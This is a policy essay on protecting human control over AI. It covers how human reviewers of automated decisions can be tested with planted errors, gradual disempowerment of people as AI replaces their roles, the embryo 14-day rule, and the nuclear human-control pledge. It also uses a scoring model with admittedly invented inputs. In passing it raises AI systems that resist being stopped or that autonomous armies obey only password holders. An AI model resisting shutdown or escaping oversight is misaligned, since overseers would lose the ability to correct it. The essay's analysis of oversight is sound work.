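Michigan's unemployment agency used software that wrongly accused people of fraud and imposed penalties of 400% of the amount they supposedly owed. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to stop using the automated functions without human review. The people it had accused had good reason to want that promise, but its value depends on how thoroughly the reviewers have time to check each case.

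Suppose software decides 400 claims a day at a benefits office, and one reviewer spends 60 seconds checking each decision. The checks take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which fills her working day and leaves no time for a phone call or a difficult file. She overturns 1% of the decisions, or four a day, and her supervisors later undo half of her reversals. Her review therefore changes the outcome of two claims a day, and the other 398 would have been decided the same way without it.

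Two a day is about 500 a year, and each of those people may be able to pay their rent because of her. The office might reasonably think that is worth a salary. But it can't tell from her 1% whether she is good at her job, as three versions of the office show.

| Daily figures | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 4 | 80 | 4 |
| Wrong decisions the reviewer overturns | 4 | 4 | 0 |
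| Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Share of all decisions overturned | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The reviewer is perfect in Office A, misses 76 mistakes a day in Office B, and does only harm in Office C. A low reversal rate may simply mean that the software is very good, just as a monarch who agrees with Parliament has no reason to refuse assent. A high rate wouldn't prove much either, because a reviewer could reach it by overturning decisions at random. Some regulators nevertheless treat frequent disagreement with the software as a sign that human review is genuine.

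The office could learn far more by planting errors. Each day a tester would add five claims with a known mistake, such as a wrong income figure, to the 400 real ones, and make sure that no false decision reached a claimant. After 20 days, the office would know how many of the 100 planted mistakes the reviewer had caught. Airport security already does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. The tester should also plant some correct decisions that look odd, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything unusual would get a perfect score.

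The test also has to track whether the reviewer's objections stand. If she catches 30 of the 100 mistakes and her supervisors reverse her half the time, the office corrects 15 of them. A reviewer who notices mistakes but is overruled needs more authority, while one who misses them may need more time or better information. To test whether more time helps, the office could give her five minutes for each claim in a random sample and see whether she catches more mistakes. If she does, the managers will learn what effective control would cost, because five minutes for every claim would take five reviewers instead of one.

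Planted errors can't show whether reviewers would catch kinds of mistake the tester hasn't thought of. Reviewers who know about the test may also be more careful while it lasts, so the office should run it permanently and not announce which claims are false. People who hold human control sacred may find it insulting to score a doctor's judgement the way airports score luggage screeners. An advocate should persuade them to accept the test before it starts, because without it she won't know whether the people who sign decisions have any influence over them.

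### Offices that outlive their influence

Tests like this work for one office at a time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a whole society could lose effective control in a similar way, without any AI system seizing power. Institutions have served people partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions would have less reason to pay attention to people, even if elections were still held on schedule.

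A parliament could reach this point without breaking any rule of human approval. Its members might vote on bills that AI systems had drafted, costed and checked, while other AI systems summarised what voters thought. Each member could still vote no. But if nobody in parliament could write an alternative or say what a bill would do, voting no would leave the old law in place, which might by then be worse. Similarly, after ten years of confirming rankings, the doctor would have the same authority as before but might no longer trust herself to choose a patient without the software.

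Reserve powers would weaken too. Juan Carlos could stop the tanks because officers passed on his orders and their men obeyed. An army of autonomous systems might accept commands only from whoever held the passwords, and it would have no conscience that a king could appeal to on television.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose influence, but it doesn't measure a loss that has already happened. People who own AI systems, or whose AI assistants faithfully represent them, might keep their influence after institutions stop needing their labour. Voters might also notice the change and reverse it while they still could. The argument is most worrying where people lose influence in small steps that each save somebody time and don't break a taboo on unsigned decisions. This is one reason to word a sacred rule around people's powers instead of formalities such as signatures.

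The hospital can watch for this problem by tracking two figures it probably already has: the share of beds for which a doctor signed, and the share that went to someone other than the software's first choice. If the first stays at 100% and the second at zero for months, the hospital is following its rule, but the doctors' review is changing no outcomes. The software may have stopped making mistakes, or the doctors may be signing without checking. To find out, someone should give a doctor a wrong ranking and see whether she signs it.

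## What to make sacred, what to leave open, and how to say it

An advocate can reduce the risk of protecting signatures that are only a formality by choosing carefully what to make sacred. She has to choose early, because supporters who have learned to refuse every trade will probably refuse her corrections too. She has four broad options.

| Option | What it would mean for the hospital | What speaks for it |
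|---|---|---|
| No sacralization | A doctor approves each bed for as long as the evidence supports it | People can quickly correct a mistaken rule, and nobody feels accused |
| Legal entrenchment | A statute requires the doctor's approval, but nobody campaigns on moral grounds | The rule can survive a bad budget year without making compromise shameful |
| Narrow core | People refuse to trade away a few powers, such as switching the software off, and treat everything else as open | The most durable protection goes to the powers that would be hardest to recover |
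| Broad sacralization | Software may never make a decision about a patient | The rule is simple and leaves a supplier few boundaries to argue over |

Ordinary law and practical argument would be suitable if most people were like the accountant, who wants a doctor's approval required only as long as doctors choose better than the AI. If the requirement turned out to cause deaths, the hospital could drop it within a year. But a supplier could also offer the hospital enough to drop it before anyone knew whether it could be restored.

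Advocates can probably rule out broad sacralization, which has the opposite fault. Schneider's defence of taboos supports it up to a point, but a rule that people must make every decision would ban the system that rescues unconscious pilots. It would also put the campaign at odds with many Americans who use AI every day and agree that it shouldn't be in charge.

That leaves legal entrenchment and a narrow core, which an advocate could combine. Both have precedents outside hospitals.

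### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Once doctors could fertilise human eggs in a laboratory, governments had to decide how long scientists could keep the embryos for research. In 1979 an American government report suggested a 14-day limit, but the limit never became law there. In Britain, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament adopted it in 1990, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*.

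The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge describes the 14-day limit on embryo research as a compromise that allowed some research despite strong opposition, particularly from religious groups. Lovell-Badge (2022) explains in *The 14-day rule* that scientists must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears. The streak is a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body and forms before the central nervous system begins to develop. The Warnock committee thought embryos deserved "some added measure of respect" compared with laboratory animals, according to *Emerging Human Embryo Research Technologies, the 14-day Rule*, but it didn't treat them as inviolable. Most people who felt no horror at an experiment on day 13 probably felt little at one on day 15.

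The limit was nevertheless widely adopted. More than 12 countries put it into law, according to The Conversation's *Limits for human embryo research have been changed*. ASHBi (2021), a research institute at Kyoto University, says scientists elsewhere respected it as if it were an international regulation. The Royal Society of Canada credits national committees that came to similar conclusions over several decades, and no mass moral campaign was needed.

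On 26 May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which writes the field's guidelines, dropped its 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab. It now recommends that reviewers consider longer experiments case by case, in several phases, and decide when each must stop, Scientific American reported. The society thought the old rule had little scientific merit but did not tell researchers to go ahead, according to MacNamara (2021), in *Scientists urge end to 14-day rule on lab-grown human embryos*. Its guidelines couldn't change any country's law.

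The limit had lasted 37 years since Warnock's report. A rule with a 5% chance of failing each year would last that long only about 15% of the time. But for most of that period the limit stopped almost nobody, because before 2016 laboratories could rarely keep a human embryo alive for much more than a week. That year two teams got close to 14 days, and five years later the guideline was gone. An advocate should expect something similar from an AI rule that requires giving up little today. The hospital may keep the rule for decades while the software is poor, then drop it soon after the software becomes good.

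The statutes held up better than the guideline because scientists could rewrite the guideline themselves but needed a legislature to change the law. So entrenchment seems to add durability even when no one holds the rule sacred.

The Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, treats the change as proof that warnings about slippery slopes were right. It could also be read as a compromise that worked for a generation and that scientists reconsidered when their knowledge changed. Which reading an advocate prefers should depend on what she is protecting. A country that regrets allowing longer embryo experiments can ban them again next year, but a new law may not help a country that regrets handing its hospitals or its army to systems it can no longer switch off.

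### The pledge on nuclear weapons

The clearest candidate for a narrow core is human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which two rival governments have endorsed. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. The United States, Britain and France had submitted a similar commitment to a review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022.

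The pledge covers one decision and leaves almost everything else open, including whether AI may analyse radar signals or recommend targets. A year later the UN General Assembly went much further and demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes.

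So three governments that had accepted human control over the decision voted against extending it to the system around it. They may have had other objections, since the resolution also looked forward to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Still, the votes suggest that the governments that matter most may accept a narrow claim but reject a broader one.

The pledge still stood in 2026, though nobody had strengthened it much. After Xi visited the White House in September, China affirmed in its account of the visit that AI "must be kept under human control". The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but with no means of enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In an October speech, India told the UN that humans should decide whether to use nuclear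 weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

Larger meetings achieved less. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their 2026 review in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, 2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* (2026) lists further points on oil, UN reform and the International Criminal Court. Neither report on that meeting mentions a commitment on AI.

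No one has had a strong reason to break the pledge either. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp describe progress since 2024 as modest and say that AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon. The pledge is in roughly the same position as the embryo limit before 2016, so an advocate can learn very little about its annual failure rate from two years of compliance.

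The pledge also leaves a large danger in place, because a president could personally order a launch after faulty software wrongly showed incoming missiles. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) argues that governments should instead set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch and test the whole system against it, as regulators do for nuclear power stations. Advocates could do both, treating the human decision as sacred while letting engineers revise the safety standard as they learn more.

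Whoever drafts such a core will have to define its terms. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

Calling the pledge itself sacred would go too far, because it is a statement by two leaders and we don't know whether either would have been offended by an offer to drop it. The pledge also draws on a horror of nuclear weapons that is much older than AI, and few people feel anything comparable about bed allocation.

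### Three powers to keep

A core for AI in general could consist of three powers.

1. People who answer to the public can stop any AI system, and nobody may build one that resists being stopped.
2. People can correct a system or replace it, without needing permission from the system or from a single supplier.
3. Whoever delegates authority to a system can take it back, and keeps the staff and skills to use it.

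The system that rescues unconscious pilots is a good test, because a core that forbade it would be wrong.

| Power | Does the rescue system preserve it? | A design that would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes: a conscious pilot can override it, and the air force can disable it | The computer ignores the pilot's override |
| Correct or replace | Yes, provided the air force can change the software or buy another system | Only the manufacturer can alter it |
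| Take back authority | Yes: the pilot flies again when he wakes up | Pilots have forgotten how to fly without it |

The test also shows that the first power must be worded carefully. If it required the person on board to be able to stop a system at every moment, the rescue would violate it. The core has to allow short gaps in this power, as long as the human gets it back.

The doctor may feel cheated by this core, because it would let software assign the intensive-care bed. She could still argue for requiring her approval as an ordinary rule, but she would need evidence that it helps patients. In return, the hospital would owe her two safeguards that a signature never guaranteed: a contract that lets it leave the software supplier, and enough doctors who can still assign beds without the software.

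The third power also removes the conflict between personal approval and self-government, because voters could hand routine bail applications to software, but not permanently. None of the three powers requires anyone to delete a system, so the core is compatible with protecting AI systems from suffering.

The core has one serious gap. All three powers act on a system, and none can undo what it has already done, such as launching a missile. People therefore need to approve irreversible acts beforehand, and the advocate could add the decision to use nuclear weapons as a fourth item. Adding every use of lethal force would fit American opinion and the pope's teaching, but it would also cover the case of the officer who believes an autonomous system would spare civilians. That would put a tragic trade-off inside the core, where the advocate's supporters are least willing to discuss one.

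### Moral arguments and practical arguments

Advocates also have to decide how to argue their case. The best evidence comes from *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022), which reports three online experiments with Americans. The first was about crime surveillance technology, and the other two were about algorithms that help companies hire staff.

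Some participants read only a neutral description of the technology. Others also read an argument against it, either a moral one about harm, bias or lost liberty, or a practical one about expense and inefficiency. In the first two experiments, the researchers had measured participants' views a week earlier, so they could account for each person's starting view.

The table compares each argument with the neutral description. The differences are in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

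| | Surveillance | Hiring | Hiring, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,151 | 1,590 | 1,015 |
| Support after a moral argument | −0.44 (harm), −0.42 (liberty) | −0.44 | −0.78 |
| Support after a practical argument | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.67 |
| Moral conviction after a moral argument | +0.24 (harm), +0.16 (liberty) | +0.22 | +0.55 |
| Moral conviction after a practical argument | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

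Both kinds of argument turned people against the technology to a similar degree. But moral arguments made people connect their view more closely with right and wrong, while practical arguments weakened that connection. Of these effects, only the −0.10 could easily be due to chance.

The third experiment also tested willingness to compromise by having participants play a game for money against someone with the opposite view. Each player chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if they picked the same one. People who had read the moral argument offered their opponents 0.16 less than people who had read the neutral description. They also gave more support to a politician who would vote against any proposal that fell short of their position. The practical argument didn't make people measurably more generous in the game than the neutral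 description did. It also made them more certain of their view, so a person can be stubborn about a technology without thinking of it as a moral issue.

The moral arguments also made people angrier and more disgusted, which may be how those arguments moralized the issue. The practical arguments made people think about financial cost, and those who did tended to have weaker moral convictions about the issue.

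Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured the effects right after participants finished reading, so they might fade within a week. Neither technology divides Americans the way abortion does, and the arguments were against a technology, which isn't quite the same as defending human control. But the findings are more relevant to this decision than most, because the experiments concerned software that judges people, and two of them replicated the main result.

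An advocate for a law on hospital beds would do better with practical arguments. They would persuade about as many people as appeals to patients' dignity, and leave them readier to accept an exemption for small hospitals. She also has an audience for them. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that 86% of business owners and executives polled agreed that full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority. The foundation also reports that voters worry more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. An executive who fears dependence on one supplier already has a reason to support the power to replace a system, even if he never thinks about patients' dignity.

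The three core powers need moral arguments, because the advocate wants people to stop weighing them against other benefits. If she defends the off switch by saying it saves money, she gives the hospital a reason to remove it when it no longer does.

Advocates can make a moral argument without accusing anyone. *Should governments moralize health?* distinguishes messages that call a behaviour good, which tend to produce praise and admiration, from those that call the alternative bad, which tend to produce blame and disgust. The campaign could praise hospitals that can still run their wards without software, without criticising nurses who draft notes with a chatbot. Praise alone probably won't create a taboo, so the campaign will also need blame, which it should reserve for organisations that give up one of the three powers.

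### Whether a campaign can be undone

Suppose the advocate succeeds, and ten years later she learns that part of her rule is killing patients. Nobody has tested whether she could undo the moral conviction she created. In the experiments, practical arguments lowered moral conviction by less than moral arguments raised it, and no participant read one kind of argument after the other.

Other research suggests that it would be difficult. People with moralized attitudes are more likely to resist group pressure and less likely to be swayed by a persuasive argument, according to Luttrell and Togans's (2021) review of earlier studies. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports that practical arguments work better on people whose views have little moral basis, and moral arguments work better on people whose views have more. So new trial results might win back the accountant but not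 the teacher. To persuade her, the advocate might have to say that it is wrong to let patients die for a principle, and that could make the opposite rule sacred.

Advocates can add moral arguments later much more easily than they can withdraw them, so they have reason to start with practical arguments and moralize only what needs it. But they can't wait indefinitely. If the software becomes excellent before anyone holds the core sacred, they will be asking people to give up benefits they already enjoy.

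### Choices to make before the campaign starts

Advocates should start with the wording, which should name the power rather than the formality. "The hospital must be able to take this decision back" is better than "a doctor must sign". A serious objection is that this weakens the sacred claim, because a missing power is harder to notice than a missing signature. The yearly afternoon without software would partly answer this if the hospital held it in public, because everyone could see whether the wards stayed open. Managers could turn the test into a ceremony by bringing in extra doctors for the day, so someone from outside should choose the date and not announce it.

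Next she should state the exceptions. People can hold a value sacred and still accept exceptions to the rules that protect it. A blind voter may take a companion into the polling booth, which breaks ballot secrecy, yet hardly anyone concludes that votes are for sale. Critics will say that a list of exceptions invites bargaining over the next one, and there is some historical support for their concern. During Prohibition, Americans bought sacramental wine from men who posed as rabbis.

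An exception to human control that protects a life is a tragic trade-off, but one that saves money concedes that the value has a price. The advocate should allow only exceptions that protect something equally serious, last a short time and end with people back in control. Suppliers will still claim that exceptions which save money save lives, so someone independent has to check their figures. Listing exceptions probably weakens the claim a little, but leaving them out would weaken it more. The first time a computer rescued a pilot by taking control, the advocate's supporters would have to condemn the rescue or admit that they never meant what they said.

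She should recruit messengers only after that, and have several camps on board before the public launch. A union leader, a general, a bishop and an executive can each give their own reasons. That is likely to work better than having one progressive campaigner borrow patriotic language, an approach that failed with conservatives. But every ally may ask for a concession, until the sacred claim is too vague to forbid anything. In the nuclear pledge, for example, the sentence that Biden and Xi could both accept left "human control" undefined. If the advocate settles the wording and the exceptions beforehand, she can ask allies to endorse the core instead of drafting it, and bargain with them over the outer rules, though she may lose a few allies.

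Finally, she should specify who may revise those outer rules, such as which beds need a doctor's approval. The task force that revised the embryo guidelines in 2021, for example, had a steering committee of 10 and a working group of 35, and it included some of the scientists whose own research had come close to the limit, according to The Hastings Center. Those scientists knew the subject well, but they also stood to gain. At the hospital, suppliers and managers could give evidence but shouldn't vote on the panel, which would be made up of doctors, patients and statisticians. The panel would meet on fixed dates and publish how many deaths it expected from each change.

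An opponent could object that under this arrangement suppliers would know exactly where to lobby, and that people who see some rules change every few years will stop believing that any are fixed. Suppliers will find someone to lobby anyway. The second objection is stronger, but a hospital that can get its night shift exempted has less reason to attack the off switch. If no part of a rule can be revised, moderates have a reason to attack all of it, as beer drinkers did under Prohibition.

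The core also needs a procedure for changing it, in case it turns out to be wrong. Sweden changes its constitution by passing the same amendment twice, with a general election in between, and a legislature could protect the three powers in the same way. Swedes could legally abolish free elections by this procedure, but having it doesn't seem to have made them more willing to. Advocates can cite this example to supporters who object that nothing open to a vote can be sacred.

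## Weighing durability against the costs: a worked example

An advocate who has drafted a narrow core can campaign for it, ask people to treat every decision about a patient as sacred instead, or settle for an ordinary law. The arithmetic below compares these three options over 20 years. Every input is invented because nobody has measured any of them for AI, so she can use the results to see which guesses her choice depends on, but not to determine which option is best.

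### Scoring three options

Each option's score is (f − c) × the number of years it is expected to survive. Here, f is the share of protected human influence that is effective, so if f is 0.80, one-fifth of that influence exists only on paper. The yearly loss from blocked automation and backlash is c. Both are fractions of the value of full effective control, so a fully effective rule that caused no losses and lasted all 20 years would score 20.

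To get the expected years, she adds up the chances that the rule is still in force after one year, two years and so on up to 20. With an annual failure rate of h, this is the sum of (1 − h)^t for t = 1 to 20. It comes to 18.03 years if h is 1%, 16.29 if it is 2%, 12.19 if it is 5% and 7.91 if it is 10%. Partisan capture has probability p and raises h to 10% from the first year.

| Step | Ordinary law | Narrow core | Broad sacralization |
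|---|---|---|---|
| Annual failure rate without capture (h) | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Expected years without capture | 12.19 | 16.29 | 18.03 |
| Chance of capture (p) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Expected years with capture | Not needed | 7.91 | 7.91 |
| Expected years overall | 12.19 | 14.19 | 12.97 |
| Effective share (f) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Yearly loss (c) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Value of each year (f − c) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
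| Score | 9.14 | 10.22 | 5.19 |

For the narrow core, the overall figure is 0.75 × 16.29 + 0.25 × 7.91, or 14.19 years. Multiplying by 0.72 gives 10.22.

Broad sacralization would last longest if both parties accepted it, but with an even chance of capture, its expected lifespan is less than a year longer than the ordinary law's. Each year under it is also worth only about half as much, because hospitals keep requiring signatures that change nothing and reject software that would save patients.

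The narrow core scores only about one point higher than the ordinary law, a small lead when every input is a guess. The scores also depend on treating the doctor's approval, which the law protects, as worth as much as the core's three powers. If those powers were worth about a tenth less, the core's lead would disappear. On the other hand, setting p to 0 for the law is generous, because parties often fight over ordinary laws.

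### How wrong the guesses can be

The next table changes one input for the narrow core at a time and leaves the ordinary law alone.

| Input for the narrow core | Starting guess | The ordinary law scores higher if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of capture (p) | 0.25 | Above about 0.43 |
| Annual failure rate (h) | 2% | Above about 3.3% |
| Effective share (f) | 0.80 | Below about 0.72 |
| Yearly loss (c) | 0.08 | Above about 0.16 |

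The failure rate is the most worrying of these. The core comes out ahead only if reverence cuts the law's 5% failure rate by at least a third. The experiments with settlers and refugees suggest that reverence makes people more stubborn when someone offers them money, but nobody knows whether it makes rules last that much longer. If reverence made no difference, h would stay at 5%, the core would score 8.00, and the advocate would have risked capture without any gain in durability.

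*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls human control "non-negotiable". Its signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden, which suggests that p, the chance of capture, is low. But human control is only one of the declaration's 33 principles, which also include bans on government bailouts for AI companies and on legal personhood for AI. The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supported the spirit of the declaration and added eight demands of its own, beginning with stronger labour rights. A bill that copied the whole list could still split the parties.

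The low c depends on the core staying narrow. If people who learn that nobody may disable the off switch start objecting to software that orders bandages, the hospital will lose useful systems that the core was meant to allow. The nine-country survey is only mildly reassuring, because Jungherr and colleagues also found that support fell as automation increased and was lower for lethal uses than for nonlethal ones. People seem to become gradually less uneasy as a system resembles an autonomous weapon less, so the hospital could still lose some useful systems. The American finding that one factor explains attitudes to very different AI applications is even less reassuring.

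Broad sacralization beats the narrow core only if p, f and c all improve. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.2 alone raises its score from 5.19 to 6.40. Raising f to 0.80 alone gives 7.78, and lowering c to 0.10 alone gives 6.48. The best two changes together, to p and f, give 9.60, and all three give 11.20. Someone who favours a broad rule therefore has to believe that the parties will stay united, that hospitals will keep human review effective, and that the software they refuse wouldn't have helped much.

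### When people can't get control back

The score counts every year equally, so a rule that collapses in year 19 scores almost as well as one that survives. That makes sense if the hospital can hire doctors and start again, but less sense for an army that has handed its weapons to a system it can no longer switch off, because the loss would continue in every later year.

In that case the advocate might care only about how much effective influence is left at year 20, which is the rule's chance of surviving until then multiplied by f. The ordinary law scores 0.29, broad sacralization 0.28 and the narrow core 0.42. The core's lead grows from about 12% on the original score to almost 50%. Its chance of capture could also be higher, up to about 57%, before the law did better.

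The core's lead shrinks if people can restore a rule each time it fails. If they have a 20% chance of doing so each year, they wait about five years on average, and counting the restored years, the ordinary law scores 12.45 and the core 12.53. If the chance is 50% a year, the law scores higher, at 13.69 to the core's 13.42. So durability is worth most where a loss would be permanent, and an advocate has little reason to make a rule sacred if people could restore it within a couple of years.

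*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* makes this concern about permanence one of its principles, saying that AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". But blocking automation also causes permanent losses, such as the death of a patient whose hospital refused good software. The year-20 figures leave out c, so an advocate who uses only those figures has decided that permanently losing control matters more than all the deaths that blocked automation causes in the meantime. That judgment may be right for an army but wrong for a hospital.

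### Why a rule might refuse good excuses

So far, f and c have not depended on how people behave when they want to get around the rule. A sign on an Oxford college lawn once read "Please keep off the grass—unless you have a good reason." In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) use this sign to introduce a mathematical model of when a rule that allows exceptions for good reasons works better than a plain prohibition.

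In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common good. Contributing is usually worthwhile, but some people face hardship, and contributing would harm them more than it would benefit everyone else. Observers, who can't reliably tell hardship from laziness, then decide whom to trust in later dealings. Under a flexible norm, they trust anyone who contributed or appears to have had a good excuse, while under a rigid norm they trust only those who contributed.

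In one of the paper's examples, a person gives up 0.5 now by contributing, and being trusted next time is worth 2. Someone impatient, who values next time only a third as much as today, values that trust at about 0.67. Under the rigid norm he would certainly lose it by shirking, and since that loss is larger than 0.5, he contributes. If the norm is flexible and a false excuse works 40% of the time, his expected loss from shirking is only 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so he shirks.

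But the rigid norm is wasteful. In the same example, someone in hardship loses 2 by contributing, while others gain only 0.75. Very patient people contribute anyway to protect their reputations, and each such contribution leaves the group 1.25 worse off overall. Lie-Panis and colleagues conclude that rigid rules trade efficiency for robustness. They expect flexible norms where people trust each other or can easily check an excuse, and rigid ones among strangers and in low-trust societies. If people are impatient enough, even the rigid norm collapses.

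A software supplier who claims that his system saves lives offers an excuse for breaking the rule. If outside statisticians can check the hospital's trials, false excuses rarely work, and the hospital can use an ordinary rule with exceptions. The public can't check an army's test results if they are secret. This difference supports rigid rules for a few powers and flexible rules for the rest. But the theory is about personal reputation, and a supplier whose only customer has no alternative may not care whether anybody trusts him.

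### Three people who would change the inputs

Michael Inzlicht thinks people should moralize as little as possible, and that when they do, their moral views should respond to evidence. He accepts that absolute rules have a place but thinks they easily lead people astray, since nobody can refute an absolute conviction that homosexuality is an abomination.

He would presumably expect c to be higher than 0.08 and to grow. A rule that ignores evidence will block more as software improves, while legislators can revise an ordinary law. If the core's c rises by one percentage point a year and the law's stays at 0.05, the core's score drops to 9.02, below the law's 9.14. So an advocate who wants the core must either show that it blocks very little even when AI is excellent, or give people a way to change it.

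Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, who led the research on moralization with Inzlicht, is more hopeful about people with strong convictions. She wants them to engage fully and get their facts right, because companies can easily dismiss inaccurate criticism, but she doesn't want them to stop moralizing AI. In her later essay, she accepts, according to Inzlicht's introduction, that an absolute moral position on AI could be reasonable, but she then asks whether it is.

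Her view matters mostly for f. A nurse who cares deeply about human control might be the only person willing to spend her evenings timing how long doctors look at each ranking. If people like her raised the core's f from 0.80 to 0.90, its score would rise to 11.64. Oldemburgo de Mello notes that some of the most ideologically extreme people also know the most about politics. Fernbach and colleagues found nearly the reverse for genetically modified food, where the most extreme opponents knew the least. Whether moral conviction leads people to inspect or only to criticize more loudly may depend on whether the campaign gives them something to inspect.

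Some proponents would reject c because they think certain boundaries should not be weighed against anything else. *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) holds that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, with no exception for a system that makes fewer mistakes. Removing c from all three options gives scores of 9.75 for the ordinary law, 11.35 for the narrow core and 7.78 for broad sacralization, so the ranking does not change. These proponents still have to ask how long a rule will last and whether it will protect real influence.

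Proponents also leave much open to evidence. The same declaration opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, only when nobody can monitor it and, if needed, halt it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely. Proponents may therefore disagree with Inzlicht less than the word "non-negotiable" suggests, and mainly about which few decisions should stay fixed regardless of the evidence.

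### Calculating about something sacred

The teacher thinks the hospital board should be ashamed of having considered an offer, and might be just as disgusted by these tables, because an advocate who multiplies human control by 14.19 years is also considering a trade. If considering a trade betrays a sacred value, the advocate has betrayed it before the campaign begins.

Part of this objection fails. Parents who compare two car seats aren't putting a price on their child, and most of the arithmetic similarly compares ways of protecting human control, by how long each would last and how much influence it would protect.

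Subtracting c is harder to defend, because it weighs human control against whatever the hospital gives up. If that includes savings on salaries, the advocate has made the exchange she wants others to find unthinkable. She could answer the teacher by counting only deaths and other serious harm in c, which makes the trade-off tragic instead of taboo. The teacher might still dislike the trade-off, but it would be strange to call someone disloyal for asking how many patients a rule would kill.

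Someone can weigh the reasons for a rule and conclude that people shouldn't weigh the rule itself against other things. In the model of rigid norms, observers who refuse every excuse can keep people cooperating where observers who judge each case can't. A person might work this out once and then refuse to judge cases, but she would have to mean it. An advocate who keeps recalculating, and plans to drop the core once p passes 43%, is treating it as a policy, much as the accountant does, and wants other people to hold it sacred without doing so herself.

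### Promoting as sacred what one finds useful

That advocate may be insincere, and somebody may find out. If a newspaper published a memo in which she wrote that she expected sacred language to cut the failure rate from 5% to 2%, her opponents would quote it for years, and her most loyal supporters would be the most insulted.

If exposure did as much damage as partisan capture and raised h to 10%, the core could bear a combined chance of about 43% for the two. Capture already accounts for 25 points, which leaves 18 for exposure. A campaign with dozens of staff and several years of emails could easily have a higher risk of exposure than that.

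People may also distrust someone who seems to calculate, even if no memo leaks. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reported that people placed more trust in those who helped without first asking what it would cost. Participants were also less likely to check the cost when they knew others were watching. This would explain why a director who studies an offer for a month looks bad even if he refuses it. But the result is shaky, because the entry of the same title in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, which failed.

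Planning doesn't by itself make an advocate insincere. The doctor may sincerely think it wrong to give up the power to switch off the software, and also conclude that a narrow claim will last longer than a broad one. Her memo would then embarrass her much less, because it would contain nothing she couldn't say in public. She could publish her reasons at the start: people can't easily recover these powers, suppliers will keep making offers, and a board under pressure is bad at telling good exceptions from bad ones.

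A drawback of publishing them is that anyone who accepts a rule for such reasons may abandon it when the reasons stop convincing him. The campaign would then gain some of the nurse's moral conviction but less of the teacher's refusal, and h might end up closer to 3% than 2%. At 3% the core scores about 9.4, still just ahead of the ordinary law, so an honest campaign could lose some durability, though not much, and stay ahead.

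A strategist who doesn't believe in the value at all has no such way out. She could hire the teacher to speak for her, and the teacher would be convincing because she means what she says. But the teacher and people like her would give up real benefits, perhaps including better care for their own families, for a principle that the strategist regards as a useful device. The strategist would be deceiving them even if nobody ever found the memo.
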